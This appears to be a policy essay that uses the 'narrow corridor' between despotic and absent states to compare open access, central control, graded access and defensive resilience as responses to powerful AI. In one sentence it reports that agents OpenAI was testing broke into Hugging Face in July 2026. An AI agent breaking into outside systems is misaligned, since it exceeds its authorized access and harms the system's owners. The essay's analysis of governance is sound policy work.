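In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), Acemoglu and Robinson plot a country's history as a path on a graph. One axis measures the power of the state, such as its ability to enforce laws and collect taxes, and the other measures the power of society, which is people's ability to organize and hold officials to account. Borrowing Thomas Hobbes's name for the state, they call one that dominates society, as in China, a "despotic Leviathan". They call one that barely functions, as in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, an "absent Leviathan", under which armed groups act largely unchecked. They argue that liberty lasts only in the corridor between the two, where state and society keep checking each other's power and both grow stronger.

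By this standard, weakening the police doesn't necessarily make people freer. Samuel Hammond's *AI and Leviathan* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) illustrates this by comparing Switzerland with Afghanistan, which are both mountainous and have strong local loyalties. Switzerland is one of the freest countries in the world and leaves a great deal to its 26 cantons, but those cantons belong to a working state. Afghanistan's state was too weak to keep order, which gave the Taliban an opening to provide it.

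Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, apply the idea to AI that matches skilled adults across a wide range of mental work. They think it could push a country out of the corridor on either side. A government could use it to watch everyone and enforce every rule. In 2022 Tesla recalled self-driving software that rolled through stop signs at empty intersections, as human drivers regularly do. Police overlook most of those drivers, but regulators could see what the software did every time, and AI could make people's behavior just as visible.

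AI could also make society harder to govern. People could use it to hide money in complicated financial structures or invent false identities, and billions of AI agents could produce more activity than officials can follow. Bullock and colleagues describe an arms race between those who want to make society transparent and those who want to keep it opaque. If the second group wins, the state may be unable to collect taxes or catch fraudsters, however many weapons it has.

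A stronger state can also be fairer. Bullock and colleagues point out that the US tax agency audits many poor families partly because their returns are simple enough for its old software to check. Better AI could examine the complicated returns of the rich.

### From a weak state to a harsh one

Hammond's *AI and Leviathan* describes how a country that starts to slip toward one side of the corridor might end up on the other. He expects private companies and individuals to adopt AI much faster than governments do, partly because the law restrains officials more than employers. If AI could detect lies almost perfectly, for example, the US Constitution would still protect suspects from having to incriminate themselves, but an employer could secretly analyze a recording of an employee's face. Liberal governments would therefore lose power relative to the rest of society. When they realized that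 AI threatened their authority, they would be tempted to clamp down hard.

Governments often struggle to use AI findings. Bullock and colleagues cite a trial in which software identified fraudulent companies and inspectors confirmed that the companies didn't exist. The tax department still responded late and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for acting on the warnings.

Hammond's example of the clampdown, in the first part of the Foundation for American Innovation essay, is the aftermath of September 11, 2001. Nineteen terrorists killed nearly 3,000 people, and within months someone had mailed letters containing anthrax and a man had tried to blow up a plane with a bomb in his shoe. The government tightened airport security and expanded surveillance. Hammond thinks it overreacted. By one estimate, fear of flying led to 1,600 extra road deaths the following year. The fear has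 faded, but many of the security measures remain.

Hammond's sequence is plausible, but a government can clamp down without first being overwhelmed. When the United States forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, its institutions were working normally and no catastrophe had occurred. Weak states also don't always become harsh ones, and some stay weak for decades.

The corridor is hard to use for forecasting because nobody has measured it well. Songhori (2026), in *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models*, notes that Acemoglu and Robinson's book doesn't plot the path of a single country. Songhori had four AI models score the power of state and society in twelve countries, decade by decade, and compared the scores with an index compiled by experts. The scores for society broadly matched the index in most of the countries tested, but the scores for changes in state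 power hardly matched it at all. That is partly because the index measured only control over territory, which barely changes in established states. But if researchers can't agree on how much stronger a state became in the past, they can't say how much stronger AI will make it, or how close a country is to the edge of the corridor.

The graph also has no separate place for AI companies. They count as part of society, but a few have more computing power than the governments that regulate them. The corridor is still a useful test, though the companies need a separate one. A proposal fails the corridor test if it deals with attackers by making the state unstoppable, or if it frees citizens by leaving nobody able to stop a gang.

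### Access for everyone

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, made a more detailed case for wide access in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), three years before Zuckerberg's essay. He was responding to proposals to license the most powerful models. He argued that a general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen because nobody can guarantee it will never do harm, so the only way to prevent misuse is to keep the full model away from the public and offer a restricted service.

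But the people inside the company would still have the full model, which is far more useful than the restricted service. Everyone who wants power would then try to get a full model too, by training their own, stealing the weights, bribing an employee, or getting a job at the company or at the agency that issues the licenses. Howard feared that powerful AI would end up with the very rich and the unscrupulous, while ordinary people had only the restricted version. He wanted the law to regulate what people do with AI instead. It would punish those who cause harm, protect sensitive equipment such as DNA printers, and make people disclose when they connect AI to critical infrastructure.

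Some of Howard's claims have not held up well. He thought that a leading model would cost about $100 million, which many companies and most governments could afford, and that gamers might train one together by pooling their graphics chips. The strongest models still come from a few companies with enormous data centers. He also argued that developing a model can't be harmful, because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. But OpenAI was still testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so a law covering only finished products would have applied too late.

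His main point, that restrictions on the public give an advantage to whoever is exempt from them, has held up better. For example, the government had early access to unreleased models in 2026.

In July 2026, companies that support open weights made their case in a joint letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter compares open models to open-source software, which supports most of the internet and which the US military uses. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies among the signatories. He reads the letter as an attempt to stop the government from limiting open models on safety grounds. Such limits were a reasonable worry after what had happened to Anthropic's Fable 5. He also quotes the letter's warning that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect." That is a good reason to have some capable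 open models for outside researchers to examine, but it doesn't show that every ability should be available to everyone.

The signatures are weak evidence about safety, because many of the companies have a commercial interest. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to people who run open models. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), Google and OpenAI joined within days, although they offer mostly closed models. Anthropic had not signed.

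Zuckerberg wants everyone to have access to powerful AI, but in Meta's essay he also supports American export controls on advanced chips. People in China could therefore download his models but would have trouble buying the best hardware to run them. He opposes restrictions on foreign open models. He also defends distillation, which means training one model on the output of another, because open developers use it to catch up. If he gets his way, the companies with the best models will find it harder to keep a long lead, which helps both the public and attackers.

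Zuckerberg also describes how the balance of power could fail even if everyone had AI. A system that improves itself might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from the same electricity. A company that had such a system and 2% of the world's computing power would have the equivalent of about twice as much computing power as everyone else combined. Zuckerberg hopes that several companies would reach this point at about the same time, and he wants them to devote most of their computing power to what their users want, though nothing in his plan would force them to do so.

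### Who controls the system

Some critics of Zuckerberg's essay share his dislike of centralization. Ben Goertzel, who has argued for decades that AI should be widely distributed, published a response the same day (summarized in Shimabukuro, 2026). He objects that power can be balanced among a system's users while one company still controls the system. If everyone's assistant runs on Meta's computers under Meta's terms, an arrangement he calls "home ownership in a company town," people have access but Meta keeps the power.

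Suppose a union uses Meta's free AI to organize a strike at one of Meta's data centers. However good the service is, Meta could change what the AI will discuss, raise the price of extra computing power or close the union's account. The fully private mode would keep Meta from reading the union's plans, but not from switching off the service.

The objection is weaker for open weights. If the union has downloaded a model, it can keep using it whatever Meta thinks. It would still depend on Meta or another large company for the next model, and Meta could stop publishing weights. In Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026), Mike Masnick agrees with much of what Zuckerberg says about openness, but recalls that Facebook sued a company that had built a service on top of its network. He suspects that Meta favors openness because it is losing the AI race, in which case its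 policy might change if it started to win.

Tech Policy Press' *No, Zuckerberg, the Future Is Not Just for Individuals* argues that removing a single center of control doesn't by itself create democracy. Billions of people could each direct an AI assistant and still have no vote on the rules that govern all of them.

Zuckerberg says he will limit his own control by having Meta's independent directors approve the safety criteria for releasing models and check that each release meets them. This is better than leaving the decision to one person, but Zuckerberg holds most of Meta's shareholder votes, so he can replace directors who refuse him.

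Many countries would depend on foreign companies even more than Americans do. Karryl Kim Sagun Trajano and Brendan Luyt, writing for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argue that access requires chips, electricity, data centers and skills as well as a low price. Singapore has these, but much of Southeast Asia has far less. A free model doesn't help a clinic much if its power is unreliable, and a government that can't run models at home has to rely on someone else's data center. The models may also work poorly in local languages.

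Trajano and Luyt compare the plan with Facebook's subsidized internet access in developing countries, which Zuckerberg defended in similar language in 2015. Facebook gained new markets, and UN investigators documented its role in spreading hate speech in Myanmar. Without claiming that subsidized access caused the violence there, Trajano and Luyt argue that a company can expand quickly into places where it has too few moderators and the government can't or won't protect people. An AI service could repeat that mistake even if it benefited each user.

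### Central control of the most dangerous abilities

*Nonproliferation* means keeping a weapon, or the means to make one, from spreading. The case for applying it to AI rests on the possibility that some attacks have no affordable defense. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that if AI can help people make cheap weapons of mass destruction, and training such AI gets cheaper every year, then more and more people will be able to make these weapons. Threats of retaliation work less well as the number of people grows, so the essay concludes that someone has to stop the spread early and needs a decisive lead over everybody else to do it.

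The essay predicts that the United States and China will take over their leading AI companies and then stop anyone else from building comparable systems. Ordinary people could still use AI once the authorities had made it safe. For example, a doctor might have a superhuman research assistant that designs medicines but can't help make a biological weapon.

This is the same reasoning as in Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, with control of AI added to surveillance of people. It is valid if such a weapon exists, the authorities can keep everyone else from getting it, and they don't use their monopoly to do something equally terrible, but each of those conditions is doubtful.

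The essay argues that life under the monopoly might be tolerable because AI would create so much wealth that a few slightly generous rulers could keep everyone comfortable at little cost to themselves. If other rulers wanted to get rid of the population, the generous ones could threaten to retaliate, much as North Korea's nuclear weapons protect it from the United States.

A reader objected that people also enjoy having power over others, often more than being generous. The reader's better argument was that North Korea's weapons protect its rulers, while its citizens have nothing with which to threaten their government. By the standard of the corridor, the essay's plan leaves society with no power and relies on rulers being kind. But the reader's alternative is also alarming. The reader argued that the masses gained political rights because firearms let a peasant kill a knight, so cheap weapons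 that favor attackers are good for freedom. The long delay between the spread of guns and democracy in Europe counts against this, and a weapon that could kill millions would threaten a peasant's neighbors as much as his king.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a more limited form of control, in which governments would keep dangerous AI from terrorists and small hostile states, as they do with nuclear material. Governments would track advanced chips, which could carry features that report their location, and stop smugglers. Developers would guard the weights of the most capable models against theft, and would detect and refuse dangerous requests, as DNA synthesis companies are supposed to do with dangerous orders.

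Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect one state to hold a monopoly on powerful AI, because they think a country that tried to dominate the world with it would provoke rivals to sabotage the project, through cyberattacks or even strikes on data centers. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The threat of sabotage might stop the United States or China from dominating the other, but it wouldn't protect citizens of either country if their own government used AI to crush dissent.

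Chips are easier to control than software because only a few factories can make the best ones. But developers need fewer and fewer chips to reach the same performance. Bullock and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power required for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 440 in three years and 55 in five. An inspector would probably notice an order for 10,000 chips, but thousands of ordinary businesses might buy 55. This supports the LessWrong essay's warning that enforcement becomes more intrusive the longer it lasts. It also suggests that tracking chips can delay the spread of an ability but can't keep it secret forever.

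Such controls also can't recall the open-weight models that people already have, the best of which are Chinese. Central control would therefore need China's agreement, and could only cover abilities that no open model has yet.

### Graded access

A less drastic approach is to decide who gets access separately for each ability and each kind of user. Everyone could have AI that teaches, translates or gives legal advice. Maintainers of important software could have AI that finds its flaws, and vetted laboratories could have AI that designs viruses for research. When a new ability appears, defenders would get it first and the public later, unless the danger remained too great.

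Anthropic's Project Glasswing, OpenAI's trusted access program and the June 2026 executive order already work partly this way. Bullock and colleagues compare limits on AI that coordinates large numbers of people to rules on access to dangerous biotechnology. Forethought's plan for preventing coups also grades access by ability.

Graded access uses the delay between the first closed model with an ability and the first open one. The policy researcher Helen Toner calls this delay an adaptation buffer. She argued in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025) that society should expect abilities to spread and use the time to prepare. Graded access is more realistic than trying to stop the spread completely, and it leaves most people with most of the benefits, because few of them need to break into computers or design viruses.

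Early release helps only the defenders who are on the list. Microsoft will always be on it, but a volunteer who maintains a small program may not know the list exists. Foreign defenders may have to wait for permission from Washington, as they did for Mythos after June. The Southeast Asian clinic that Trajano and Luyt have in mind may find it easier to download a Chinese model than to persuade an American company to trust it.

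Checking users also has limits. If a program admits 200,000 security specialists and one in 10,000 is dangerous, 20 dangerous people will have the tool. For hacking, the benefits may outweigh the risk, since the other 199,980 are repairing systems. For a contagious virus, one dangerous person could be enough to start an epidemic, so the list would have to be very short, and even then it might include an insider like Bruce Ivins.

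Whoever keeps the list of approved users gains power. Officials could leave out a newspaper's security staff or an opposition party, and a company could favor its customers. Written criteria, a right of appeal and several independent gatekeepers would reduce this danger, but none of the American system's criteria had been published by autumn 2026. Howard's argument also implies that every grade of access below the top leaves its users at a disadvantage. This matters most for abilities useful in politics, such as planning and persuasion.

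### Defensive technology and resilience

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, focused on which technologies people choose to build, whereas the other proposals mostly concern who gets AI. In *My Techno-Optimism* (2023) he proposed "d/acc", short for defensive (or decentralized, or democratic) acceleration. Society would speed up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, such as vaccines, air filters, secure software and encryption. He argued that freedom does well where defense is easy, as in mountainous Switzerland, because people there rely less on a powerful ruler for protection and can resist one more easily.

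Buterin's approach appeals to people who want to stay in the corridor between a dangerous public and a dangerous state, because it avoids the choice between them wherever a good defense exists. For example, an air filter protects a school from a virus without giving anyone power over the pupils. A tracking system might also stop the virus, but the government could use it against its critics.

Hammond reaches a similar conclusion through a thought experiment in which everyone suddenly has cheap glasses that can see through walls and clothes. People could get used to having no privacy, put up better walls, or let the government inspect everyone's glasses. Hammond thinks that developing defensive AI faster offers the best hope of making defense the easiest of the three. He supports open models, but warns that if the means of attack spread faster than the defenses, releasing everything at once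 could bring about the surveillance state that advocates of openness fear.

*Resilience* means limiting the harm when an attack succeeds and recovering quickly, for example with backups, spare hospital beds or a power grid that engineers can restart by hand. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued for it in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). A model asked to write a friendly email has no information about whether a fraudster will send it, so email filters and bank checks are a better way to catch the fraud than restricting the model. They also warned that keeping AI in a few hands creates single points of failure. In *The Missing Quadrant in Responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan called resilience the most neglected defense against AI's risks. They expect AI to be transformative, but think that changes in people and organizations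 will determine how fast its effects arrive.

That last point is reassuring about how fast AI will change the economy but less reassuring about attacks, because hospitals and water companies usually change more slowly than criminal gangs.

The LessWrong essay argues that the cost of defense grows exponentially as threats multiply, while an attacker can choose the least protected target. For example, releasing two pandemics at once is cheaper than preparing for two. But this doesn't show that costs grow exponentially. If ten threats each needed a separate $10 billion defense, the total would be $100 billion, so the cost would grow only in proportion to the number of threats. Clean indoor air would also help against several diseases for the same price. The essay is right that attackers can choose their target. Defenses against nine threats don't help with the tenth, and if the tenth has no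 defense, somebody has to keep the weapon away from attackers.

Buterin seems to accept that defenses might not be ready in time. In *d/acc: One Year Later* (2025) he discussed an emergency measure that could cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would need new permission every week from three international bodies. The permission would cover either every chip or none, so that no government could switch off only its rivals' chips. Like other plans to control chips, this form of central control would be difficult because every important manufacturer and country would have to take part.

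### The four proposals compared

| Proposal | Lone attackers | An abusive government | Powerful AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access for everyone | Relies on police, control of materials, and defenders with the same tools | Gives citizens tools that are hard to withdraw if the weights are open | Weakens their hold on models, but not on chips and data centers |
| Central control | Keeps dangerous abilities from them for as long as the controls work | Adds to its power and relies on its restraint | Puts them under the state, or makes them part of it |
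| Graded access | Delays them while defenders prepare | Lets officials favor or exclude users if they control the list | Makes them gatekeepers unless someone else sets the rules |
| Defensive technology and resilience | Makes attacks fail or do less harm, where a defense exists | Protects privacy through encryption, but does little against armed force | Does little directly |

Companies do well under most of these arrangements. Open weights take away some of their control, but none of the proposals by itself spreads ownership of the data centers. A country would need other measures to do that, such as competition law, public computing centers or rules that let customers switch providers easily. Bullock and colleagues suggest updating competition law to deal with concentrated markets.

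The proposals are easier to combine than their supporters sometimes suggest. A government could fund vaccines and secure software, leave most AI open, and restrict a few abilities in biology. The proposals conflict mainly over particular abilities. Once a developer publishes the weights of a model that can help design a virus, no one can control that model centrally or grade access to it, so defenses are the only option left.

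This is a reason to wait before publishing such a model, because the developer can still publish it later but can't withdraw it once it is out. Restrictions can be hard to reverse too. An agency that decides who may use AI will have staff, allies and reasons to continue, and the security measures of 2001 outlasted the fear that produced them. A restriction that expires on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it would meet part of this objection, though the legislature would still have to be willing to let it expire.
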